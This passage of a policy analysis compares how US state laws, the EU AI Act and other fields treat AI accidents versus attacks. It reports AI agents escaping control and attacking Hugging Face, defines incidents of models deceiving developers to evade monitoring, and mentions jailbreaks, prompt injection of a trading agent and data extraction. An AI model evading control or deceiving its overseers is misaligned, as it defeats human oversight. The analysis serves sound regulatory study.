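Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

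The three state laws apply to "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" can use the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act.

| | Who must do what | Malicious use | Loss of control | Theft of weights |
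|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. | In the risk definition for weapons. For other crimes, only if the model acts without meaningful supervision. | In the risk definition. | Not listed by itself in the definition, but the plan must cover the protection of unreleased weights. |
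| New York, RAISE Act | The same, but reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers also file a disclosure statement. | As in California. | As in California. | As in California. |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, but reports go to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Large developers also have a yearly independent audit. | As in California. | As in California. | As in California. |
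| EU, AI Act and code | Developers that sign the code assess systemic risks, reduce them to an acceptable level and report to the EU's AI Office. | Among the systemic risks. | Among the systemic risks. | A separate commitment to security. |

California's legislators stated the broad view openly. The findings at the start of SB 53 refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The corresponding finding in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions catastrophic risks but does not include that phrase. The difference has little effect because the two laws define catastrophic risk in the same way, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts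 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition virtually identical.

All three definitions begin with a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The wording resembles negligence law, but the model only has to contribute to the harm, so a developer can't leave terrorists out of its plan by arguing that the terrorist would be the main cause.

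The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. The first is giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, but only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The third is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

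The supervision requirement can make the definition treat similar attacks differently. Suppose two men use AI to extort money from hospitals, and each does more than $1 billion of damage. One has a chatbot write the malicious program, then runs it himself and supervises every step. The other tells an AI agent to extort the hospitals and leaves it unsupervised. The second case fits the definition, but the first doesn't seem to fit any part of it. Both men intended harm and used a model to cause it, so neither intent nor the direction of the harm explains the difference. California's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a concern, but the definition leaves out much of it.

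The attack on the swimming pool would be outside all three laws because eight injuries are far too few. The bathers would have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence.

One exclusion addresses the argument that the attacker could have gone elsewhere. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that is publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots). A developer can therefore exclude a risk because the information is in a library book, but not because a competitor's chatbot provides it. This prevents the developers in the monitoring example from using one another as an excuse, at least when deciding which risks their plans have to cover.

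Theft of weights is not one of the three kinds of involvement, but the definition includes risks from a developer's "storage" of its model. If terrorists steal a model and use it to make a biological weapon, the risk seems to count because of what they do with it. Theft by a competitor who wants to save on research would not count. Whatever the thief's motive, a large developer must describe in its published plan how it protects unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

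### A duty to plan and a duty to pay

The state laws require developers to plan for attackers but don't penalize them for the harm attackers cause. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own plan. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for a repeated violation. In all three states, a developer could follow its plan exactly and owe no penalty under the law even if a terrorist killed 60 people with its model's help. A developer that broke a promise in its plan could owe $1 million even if nobody was harmed, which gives developers a reason to promise little.

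The victims might still sue for negligence. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave existing rights and remedies in place, though the RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue. A developer's published plan could help them, as evidence of what the developer considered reasonable. But the RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's freedom to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. A developer in New York could therefore argue that a terrorist was responsible for an attack, even though the law required the developer to prepare for such attacks.

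A different Illinois bill would protect developers much more. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* covers harm that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion in damage. The harm must come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through criminal conduct that a model carries out with no meaningful human intervention. A developer would not be liable if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had followed the protocol, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk, so a developer that met the other conditions could carelessly overlook an obvious jailbreak and owe nothing to the families of 200 people killed in a chemical attack.

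The bill would protect the developer in the same way if its model caused the deaths on its own. A broad definition can extend a developer's immunity as well as its duties. Somebody might reasonably think a developer shouldn't be liable for a terrorist's crime but should be liable when its own model runs out of control. To write that into law, a legislature would have to separate the two kinds of harm.

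### Safety and security in the European code

The AI Act also has one broad category of risk. *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's website, includes risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" in that category. According to CSET, an American research centre, the code requires developers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

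The code separates safety from security only in its safeguards. In the commitments listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, developers promise "safety mitigations" for systemic risks in general, including those from terrorists and runaway models. They separately promise "security mitigations" against "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". The division depends on whether harm comes through the model or is done to it, so malicious use belongs mainly to safety, even though the user intends the harm.

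Under the code, a developer doesn't have to make the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. A thief would gain little from such a model. Under the American laws, by contrast, a developer can't excuse a model for providing dangerous information on the grounds that another model offers the same information.

Developers also commit to defining clear responsibilities for managing systemic risks at every level of the organisation, and to giving the people responsible enough resources. The carmaker's safety and security teams both missed the doctored stop signs, and this commitment addresses that gap more directly than either definition does, because the company has to name who is responsible.

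The code also partly answers Selbst's question about what reasonable care looks like. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, though they may use something less advanced if it can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. Jailbreaks still get past even the best precautions, but a regulator can at least compare one developer's precautions with the best that others have achieved.

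*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes linking the Act's idea of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to the principle in safety regulation that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit, which is a stricter standard than Hand's test. In the example where half of the attackers could switch to another chatbot, monitoring cost $300,000 and prevented $180,000 of harm. The developer could leave out monitoring under Hand's test, but might not be able to under the British standard, because $300,000 is probably not grossly out of proportion to $180,000.

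### Regulators, police and intelligence services

After the attack on the swimming pool, a regulator would want the developer to block the jailbreak and warn other companies that afternoon. The police might want the developer to leave the employee's account open for a few days so they can identify him and collect evidence for a trial. If he turned out to be working for a foreign government, an intelligence service might want to watch him secretly for months. All three could be doing their jobs properly and still interfere with one another's work.

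With a single definition, the regulator learns of the incident whatever the cause. That is valuable on the first morning, when the developer may know only that some water got very hot and that its model was somehow involved. If accidents went to one agency and attacks to another, the developer would have to guess which had happened before it knew whom to tell.

Under the state laws, reports go first to different offices, none of which is a police force in the ordinary sense. California uses its emergency services office, and New York uses a branch of its financial regulator. For Illinois, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026) names the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, together with the Attorney General.

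When an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, all three laws also give the developer 24 hours to tell an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", such as the police or a public safety agency. So the developer still has to sort accidents from attacks in the most urgent cases, when it has the least time. A sensible developer that didn't know which had happened would inform both the police and a public safety agency.

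In less urgent cases, the information may go no further than the office that receives it. California's emergency services office can pass reports to the federal government or other state agencies but doesn't have to, and New York's office has similar discretion. A report that somebody has stolen a model's weights and used the model to injure people could therefore stay with a financial regulator in New York, unless an official there recognised that it might interest an intelligence service. California's officials must also "strongly consider" national security before they pass a report on, which may make them slower to share the reports that matter to intelligence services. The state laws barely cover the intelligence services' own use of AI, since lawful federal activity is not a catastrophic risk under any of them.

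A broad definition gives regulators more information, but not the power to make arrests or clearance to see secret intelligence. Illinois comes closest to combining the roles. Under the pre-signature version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Attorney General receives the reports and is the only official who can sue for penalties. A developer that reports a theft of its weights may therefore be giving the Attorney General evidence that it broke its own security plan.

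## Should accidents and attacks be reported through one channel?

An accident report is most useful when many people read it. If a warehouse robot crushes a worker's hand because its camera can't see dark gloves, every warehouse with the same robot should hear about the problem that day. But suppose a thief discovers that a certain sticker on his jacket makes the robot ignore him. A detailed report would help the other warehouses, but it would also help other thieves copy him. A government that calls both events safety problems still has to decide who should read each report and how much of it to publish.

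### A form for accidents

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and the standards bodies ETSI and ISO are considering building on it. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI website, warns that security specialists may not adopt the framework because it lacks information they need. The article gives its authors' opinions, not those of the OECD or its member countries.

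It sorts six cases from public databases by whether an attacker caused them. In the three accidents, a British traffic camera misread the writing on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined somebody who had nothing to do with it; Amazon's Alexa recommended a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old girl; and a Character.ai chatbot allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide. In the three attacks, fraudsters in China allegedly used face-swapping software to get past facial recognition; a hate campaign allegedly led Google to show antisemitic pictures for the phrase "Jewish baby strollers"; and somebody allegedly used fraudulent prompts to make an AI trading agent transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency.

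To prevent another wrongful fine, the camera's makers mainly need to know what the camera saw and what happened next. Whoever runs the trading agent also needs to know how the attacker got his prompts into it, how much skill that took and who else knows the method. *Position: Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024), a longer paper that shares authors with the article, counts 29 fields in the OECD framework, covering matters such as who suffered harm and what kind. None of the fields concerns attackers or their ability to exploit a weakness.

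Security specialists use that information to decide whom to tell. According to the article, if attackers already know about a weakness, there is little reason to keep it secret. If very few people know, it is usually better to keep it quiet until the makers have fixed the product.

Using a security form for everything would cause the opposite problem. An official reporting the traffic fine would have to write "not applicable" beside the attacker's identity, skill and method, and might give less thought to how the wrongly fined person could appeal. The article warns that if security professionals demand detailed attack records for human rights or robotics incidents, they may obscure the information that makes the common framework valuable.

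The paper suggests that the framework could either explicitly leave security incidents to a separate process or add fields that people fill in only when reporting an attack. It notes that extra fields would suit the framework's flexible design and benefit from the international agreement behind it. With either remedy, the paper calls for a clear way to turn an accident report into a security report.

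Extra fields seem the better choice, but their usefulness depends heavily on the question that triggers them. The article distinguishes "AI security", which concerns attacks on AI systems, from "offensive AI", which concerns attacks that use them. If the form asked "Did anyone attack the AI system?", the dental practice whose records the malware locked would answer no, because the criminal had only sent the chatbot an ordinary request. The practice would then never see the fields about the attacker, which investigators would need filled in. It would be better to ask whether anyone intended the harm, and to allow "don't know" as an answer.

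### From accident to attack

Suppose a housing association uses a chatbot to answer tenants' questions. The chatbot runs on a model used by 500 organisations, each of which has trained its own copy on its customers' records. On Monday a tenant types in the error code from his broken boiler, a long run of repeated characters, and the chatbot replies with another tenant's name, address and bank details.

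The association reports an accident. On Thursday an engineer reads the chatbot's logs and finds that another account sent the same characters 4,000 times over the weekend, collecting different tenants' details each time, so the association now has to report an attack.

| | Monday: accident | Thursday: attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Which system failed, whose details it revealed and what harm followed | The same, plus the attacker's method, the skill it required and how many people know it |
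| Recipients | The developer, the data protection regulator and the affected tenant | The same, plus the police, the other affected tenants and, in confidence, the other 499 organisations |
| Publication | A full account | A summary without the boiler code until the developer has blocked the attack |

Bieringer and colleagues would add the model's exact version. They would also record the attacker's steps, so that investigators can tell whether the attack exploited the AI itself or bypassed ordinary computer security.

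Monday's full account would include the boiler code. Because nobody yet suspects a crime, the association might publish the code, which someone could then use to commit one. An accident can reveal a weakness just as well as an attack can, so the decision to withhold a detail should depend on whether somebody could repeat the event on purpose, not on whether this event was deliberate.

How long to keep the code secret depends on how many criminals know it. Suppose the developer needs four weeks to repair the model, and each criminal who knows the code can rob two organisations a week. If the developer published a warning now, 400 of the 500 organisations would block the code that day and the other 100 would do nothing. If three criminals know the code, keeping it secret leads to 24 robberies (3 × 2 × 4), while publication could lead to 100, because any criminal could then rob the organisations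 that did nothing. If 50 criminals know it, secrecy leads to 400 robberies and publication still leads to at most 100. Publication becomes the better choice once 13 criminals know the code.

Telling the 500 organisations in confidence might prevent most of the robberies in both cases, but that many people are unlikely to keep a secret for four weeks.

This calculation assumes that the developer can repair the model. In ordinary software, a flaw is often a specific mistake that an engineer can correct. Bieringer and colleagues point out that many attacks on AI have no reliable remedy, because an attacker can vary the input in countless ways. If the developer blocks the boiler code, the attacker may only have to change a few characters. The four weeks might then become four months, and the secret might get out anyway.

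Bieringer and colleagues propose "disclosure datasets" as a partial answer. Organisations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches for developers to use in strengthening their next models. Batches would also reduce paperwork, since an attacker can send thousands of slightly different inputs, too many to give each one the attention that a major software flaw receives.

Thursday's conclusion might be wrong too. Perhaps the 4,000 messages came from a tenant's faulty phone, which kept resending his question. Bieringer and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove what caused a model's behaviour, let alone who caused it. A single office could take the report on Monday and pass the case on later, as aviation investigators hand a case to the police when they suspect a crime. The office would need to keep the case open and let the association correct its report.

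### What the law counts as an incident

American and European laws use similar names for the incidents that companies have to report, but the names cover different events.

| Law and term | Malicious use | Theft of weights | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53: "critical safety incident" | Only if it causes harm on a catastrophic scale, in one of the ways the law lists | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Office of Emergency Services |
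| New York, earlier RAISE bill: "safety incident" | Malicious use of the weights and unauthorised use of a model, if there was evidence of greater risk | Yes, on the same condition | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended: "critical safety incident" | As in California | As in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU, high-risk systems: "serious incident" | Not mentioned, but may count if it leads to a listed harm | Not by itself | National market surveillance authorities |
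| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk: "serious incident" | As above, with a separate deadline for cyberattacks | Yes | The EU's AI Office |

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but each counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The fourth requires no injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

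A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal a developer's best model, and SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt, which might be a year later. The law includes attackers in its definition, as the broad view of safety recommends, but its reporting threshold is so high that the government may never receive the most useful warning about them.

New York's legislature first considered a much lower threshold. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, covered theft, malicious use or escape of the weights, unauthorised use of a model, critical failures of its controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. An incident counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The law firm Willkie (2025) described the same test in July 2025.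 The amended Act, also published by the Senate, replaced this definition with California's but kept the shorter deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition is based on harm and doesn't mention intent, so an attack can count. It is less clear whether it counts as an "incident" when a criminal uses a system that works normally, and DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined.

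The European Commission published draft guidance to clarify the terms and invited comments until November 2025. The draft's examples of incidents include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, according to the law firm Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. An attacker could cause any of these, but they read like a list of faults. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026.

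The EU has a separate reporting template for general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of weights, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The shorter deadline for theft than for a death may make sense because a quick warning could help others prevent harm from the stolen model. Developers use one template and the deadline depends on what happened, which is a small example of what conditional fields could do.

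The American forms are much simpler. California's and New York's must both include the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither law requires a field for whether anyone intended the harm, so an official may have to infer intent from the description.

Both states also keep the reports secret, whatever the cause. The public can't get California's reports through records requests, and the versions shared with legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The state's emergency services office will produce an annual summary without companies' names. Secrecy makes sense for attacks, but it also hides accidents. If one developer finds a dangerous fault in January, another with the same fault might have to wait for next year's summary to learn about it, and the summary may not give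 enough detail to help.

### What developers have reported

Secrecy also makes it hard to know how well the system works. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state's emergency services office to submit its first summary by 1 January 2027. New York's is due a year later.

The best public test so far is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. Jonathan Snow, a senior official at California's emergency services office, told a state hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, which didn't trigger California's AI law either.

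LawAI, a legal research group, is less certain, calling it "far from clear" whether the breach would have triggered the reporting rules in California, New York or Illinois. Under California's definition, loss of control wouldn't count by itself because nobody was hurt. But the incident might have qualified even without an injury if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring. Someone would have had to decide whether the agents had done so and whether the test was designed to provoke it.

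In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies and outside experts to recommend changes to the law. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that one proposal was to expand the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss-of-control incidents like this one. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says that advocates of stricter regulation also wanted a lower threshold. The recommendations Newsom released in November call for more incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

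If legislators change only the rule on loss of control, they will close half of the gap. When no one was hurt, a developer would have to report an agent's escape but not the theft of the whole model. Both are warning signs of later harm, and both mean the developer has lost control of a dangerous system.

### Counting accidents and attacks

Knowing what share of AI incidents are deliberate would help, but the main databases are poorly suited to measuring it. A revised version of Bieringer and colleagues' paper compares nine collections as of June 2025. The OECD's monitor had more than 4,500 entries and the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, had more than 1,000. Both, like three of the smaller collections, mix ethical problems, ordinary computer security, attacks on AI systems and the use of AI to attack others. The comparison shows which kinds of incident each collection covers, but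 not how many of each kind.

Any percentage would also depend on what counts as one incident. Suppose a database contains 99 accidents and the attack on the housing association. Attacks make up 1% of the entries if the attack is recorded once, but about 98% if each of the attacker's 4,000 messages is recorded separately. Neither method is obviously wrong, since each message revealed a different tenant's details.

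Bieringer and colleagues found that most of the databases rely on public material such as news stories and research papers, and that only one uses anonymous reports. Parents whose child got dangerous advice from a chatbot may tell a journalist, but a company that has lost its customers' data to an attacker has good reason to keep quiet. Such databases therefore probably undercount attacks on AI systems, though nobody can tell from the entries by how much.

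Some cases will remain unclassified even after investigation. In one kind of data poisoning, the attacker corrupts only the training examples that concern a particular group of people. Bieringer and colleagues say investigators find it especially hard to tell whether such damage was deliberate. If a bank's model starts rejecting loan applications from one district, the cause could be sabotage or badly chosen data. If a database offered only "accident" and "attack" as categories, somebody would have to guess, and the totals would look more certain than they are.

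### Reporting a flaw before it causes harm

The OECD framework is based on harm, so it covers attacks that have happened but not every weakness that would make one possible. For example, a researcher who discovers the boiler code before anyone has misused it has no incident to report.

Software engineers have had a system for reporting flaws since 1999, when the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures database began listing publicly known ones. A researcher normally tells the software's maker first and publishes the flaw after an agreed period. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a similar process for AI that would cover more than security vulnerabilities. For example, a hiring program might rank women below equally qualified men. No attacker is involved, but somebody still has to tell the maker, check that the flaw is real and warn employers.

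The strongest case for a single channel is probably that when someone first finds a flaw, nobody knows whether it will cause an accident or help an attacker. But the channel may reflect its designers' priorities. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that vendors and researchers tend to concentrate on technical vulnerabilities, while most real incidents involve harmful content. Some vendors had no way to receive reports.

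Disclosure can work badly even for a recognised security problem such as jailbreaks. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, many developers offer no official way to report one. Those that do almost always require confidentiality agreements, which can prevent researchers from ever telling governments or other developers. Each developer also grades the severity of its jailbreaks by its own unpublished rules, so one company may treat a flaw as an emergency while another treats it as minor.

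Under such an agreement, the researcher with the boiler code could tell only the developer. If the developer did nothing, the 500 organisations would never find out, and neither would other developers whose models might have the same weakness. Bieringer and colleagues want an independent third party to oversee security reporting and advise those affected. They also suggest reproducing the underlying problem on a public model with harmless data. The researcher could then show other developers that a long run of repeated characters can make a model reveal its training data, without giving them the housing association's model or any tenant's address.

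## What happened in other fields that joined or separated safety and security?

Nuclear power stations, airlines and hospitals had to deal with both accidents and attackers long before AI developers did. Nuclear power and aviation have separate rules for safety and security. US medical device rules began with safety and added security later, while the US government put disaster relief and counter-terrorism into one department. No country ran two versions of the same industry side by side, so these histories can't prove that one arrangement is better, but each arrangement had its own typical problems.

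### Nuclear power

Nuclear engineers distinguish safety from security by intent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, has an advisory group for each. In 2023 the two groups published a joint report, *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, which gives their opinions and not necessarily the agency's. They wrote that people had mostly worked on safety and security independently, and called for a change of attitude.

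One explanation for the separation of nuclear safety and security is that they developed in response to different events. Most governments considered nuclear safety a national matter until 1986, when the Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material over a wide area. Within a year, states had agreed on two conventions, one on early warning of accidents and one on assistance afterwards. They added two more in the 1990s. Work on security began with the fear that someone would steal uranium or plutonium for a bomb. A convention on protecting nuclear material came into force in 1987. In 2005, after years of smuggling and the attacks of 11 September 2001, states strengthened it and adopted another convention against nuclear terrorism. These security treaties require states to make certain acts crimes, which would not help prevent an accident such as a leaking pipe.

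Thinking only about accidents left at least one gap in the security of the sealed radioactive sources that hospitals and factories use. The prevailing view was once that the most radioactive sources were "self-protected", so ordinary precautions against accidental exposure seemed to be enough. The radiation will probably deter a thief who values his health, but it may not deter a terrorist who is willing to die. According to the advisory groups, the prevailing view changed drastically as terrorism increased.

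The nuclear industry also divides the work in a way that AI regulators could copy. For accidents, the company that runs a plant works out a "design basis accident", and the regulator reviews it. The plant must be able to withstand this accident without an unacceptable release of radiation. For attacks, the government defines a "design basis threat", which specifies how many attackers the plant must be ready for, what weapons and explosives they have, and whether they have inside help. If an attack exceeds that threat, the state may have to send its own forces.

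A power company knows more about its pumps than the government does, but less about terrorists than an intelligence service does. AI developers usually write their own threat models for both attacks and accidents. A government could instead tell them to protect a model's weights against, say, ten skilled hackers with $5 million and one bribed employee, and leave them to look for faults in their own systems. The government would have to distinguish attacks from accidents, but it wouldn't need a separate regulator for each.

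Countries with nuclear power have tried both arrangements. The IAEA advisory groups list Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States as countries where one organisation regulates both safety and security, and Australia and France as countries with two. They found that single regulators were becoming more common, and thought that having the responsible staff in one organisation might help. They didn't compare accident or theft records between the two sets of countries, so their view is informed opinion rather than evidence that a single regulator prevents more harm. Even a single regulator has to work with the police, intelligence services and customs officers, and the groups considered it unrealistic to give a regulator its own law enforcement.

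Merging the rules has proved harder than merging the regulators. Five committees and a commission support the IAEA's safety standards, while one committee supports its security guidance. In 2009 a joint task force imagined combining the two series under a single "Commission on Safety and Security Standards", but this had not happened by 2023. The advisory groups wanted a common process for writing both series. But they did not see merging the fundamental principles as a simple solution, because governments would still need a separate account of what a national security system must contain. The IAEA has continued to publish advice on how safety and security interact, including *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) and *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces Between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024).

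The advisory groups also recommended one common glossary, because the IAEA's existing glossaries use some terms differently, which can hamper cooperation. They wanted "safety" and "security" to keep separate meanings in it. This is some evidence for separate definitions, because even groups that wanted safety and security specialists to work more closely together supported them.

The reason for closer work between nuclear safety and security is partly physical. IAEA slides give the example of a reactor's containment structure, which keeps radioactive material in after an accident and also protects the reactor from a terrorist assault. But barriers that delay intruders can also delay staff who are responding to an accident or trying to escape. If safety and security teams planned the building separately, they might pay for two walls where one would do, or put a locked gate across a fire exit.

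Information is harder to combine, because nuclear safety depends on openness and security often depends on secrecy. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding as evidence that the United States could share safety techniques more easily than security techniques. The paper supports that claim only indirectly, because Ding asks when a state will help a rival with nuclear safety and security technologies and doesn't set out to test which kind is easier to share.

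States sometimes cooperate on security. China and the United States jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject. Experts from both countries nevertheless met at the centre in July 2026.

For AI, labelling work "safety" or "security" is a poor guide to whether a government can share it. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is safety research under the broad definition, but its questions and correct answers might help a terrorist. General advice on locking a server room is security work, but almost anyone could read it without harm. An official deciding what to send abroad would do better to ask how a hostile reader could use the material.

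The nuclear comparison also has technical limits. Fearnley and Habli describe nuclear power systems as largely closed, with well-specified boundaries and clear thresholds for failure. They write that current AI systems are often unpredictable, largely opaque and closely connected to other systems. Stolen model weights are also harder to contain than stolen plutonium, because a thief can copy them before the police recover them.

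### Aviation

Aviation has separate international rules for investigating accidents and for preventing "unlawful interference", such as hijacking. Qi and colleagues describe two systems that need different expertise and resources. Safety officials enforce standards for aircraft and procedures for flying them, while security officials handle passenger screening, cockpit doors and armed officers on board.

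When an aircraft crashes, however, it may be unclear which system failed. The U.S. Code gives the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents to find their causes, priority over other federal investigators. Other agencies can take part but have no say in the Board's decision on probable cause. If the Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chairman, determines that a crash may have been an intentional crime, priority passes to the FBI. The Board can still continue its own investigation (U.S. Code, 2011). The U.S. Code's *Investigation of aircraft piracy and related violations* makes hijackings the FBI's responsibility.

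This arrangement suits cases in which the cause is uncertain. A named official can make the decision on reasonable suspicion, and neither agency has to stop work. The explosion of TWA Flight 800 near New York in 1996 shows why it is useful for both to continue. The FBI spent more than a year looking for evidence of a bomb or missile and found none. The NTSB eventually concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded. If the safety investigators had stopped work when the FBI arrived, similar tanks on other aircraft might have received much less attention.

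The same rule could apply to an AI incident. Investigators can fence off wreckage and keep the airline away from it, but most of the evidence about a chatbot is in its developer's logs, and the victims may want to sue that developer. A law that moved priority from one agency to another would achieve little unless it also required the developer to preserve the logs for both agencies.

Separate safety and security systems can also interfere with each other. After the September 2001 attacks, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In March 2015, on a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, the captain left the cockpit and the co-pilot locked him out. The *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) from BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, gives the timeline. Twenty-nine seconds after the captain left, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to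 100 feet. About four minutes after the captain left, the buzzer sounded to request entry. A minute later, knocking began and continued for three and a half minutes. The co-pilot flew the aircraft into a mountain and killed all 150 people on board.

Euronews (2015) reported that some airlines required a cabin crew member to enter the cockpit whenever one pilot stepped out, but Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, did not. The cockpit door was effective at keeping passengers out, but it also kept out everyone who could have stopped the co-pilot.

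According to FlightGlobal, BEA acknowledged that the secure door contributed to the crash but recommended no change to it because the investigators considered attacks from outside the cockpit a greater risk. An example with invented figures shows how this can be reasonable. In a billion flights, intruders would crash 10 aircraft with ordinary doors and 1 with reinforced doors. Pilots alone in the cockpit would try to crash 2, and the rest of the crew could break through an ordinary door in time to prevent 1 of these crashes. The total would be 11 crashes with ordinary doors and 3 with reinforced doors.

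| Per billion flights | Crashes by intruders | Crashes by a lone pilot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary door | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Reinforced door | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reinforced door, and a second person who stops half of the attempts | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The reinforced door doubles the deaths from suicidal pilots but still saves eight aircraft. Keeping a second person in the cockpit saves one more, if that person isn't also dangerous. The figure for intruders is the least reliable, because hijackers would notice if airlines went back to ordinary doors.

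Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released* says that BEA made 11 recommendations, which focused on evaluating pilots' mental health, balancing medical confidentiality against public safety, and supporting pilots. The co-pilot had feared losing his licence, and private doctors who knew of his severe illness had not told the authorities. While French prosecutors ran a criminal inquiry, BEA, an accident investigator, examined the deliberate killing and found weaknesses that a regulator could correct. Security specialists might have missed these weaknesses if a rule had sent every case of deliberate harm to them.

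AI developers face a version of the cockpit door problem. A company might protect a power grid from hackers by letting only its AI agent change the grid's settings. If the agent then behaves badly, the same restriction stops engineers from correcting the settings. The comparison works well for physical controls and computer access. It doesn't help much with a chatbot that gives a criminal useful advice, since that case doesn't involve restricting anyone's access.

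### Medical devices

Before an American company can sell a pacemaker, it has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's quality rules required a form of risk management, but as Qi and colleagues describe it, this was a safety framework that did not ensure manufacturers considered cybersecurity. In 2014 the FDA issued guidance asking them to do so explicitly, and in 2022 Congress passed a law that required it.

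Manufacturers had good reason to think about attackers by then. In 2008 academic researchers showed that they could use radio equipment to change the settings of an implanted heart defibrillator. Such an attack can injure a patient as badly as a software fault can, so a manufacturer could have treated it as an ordinary safety risk without any new law.

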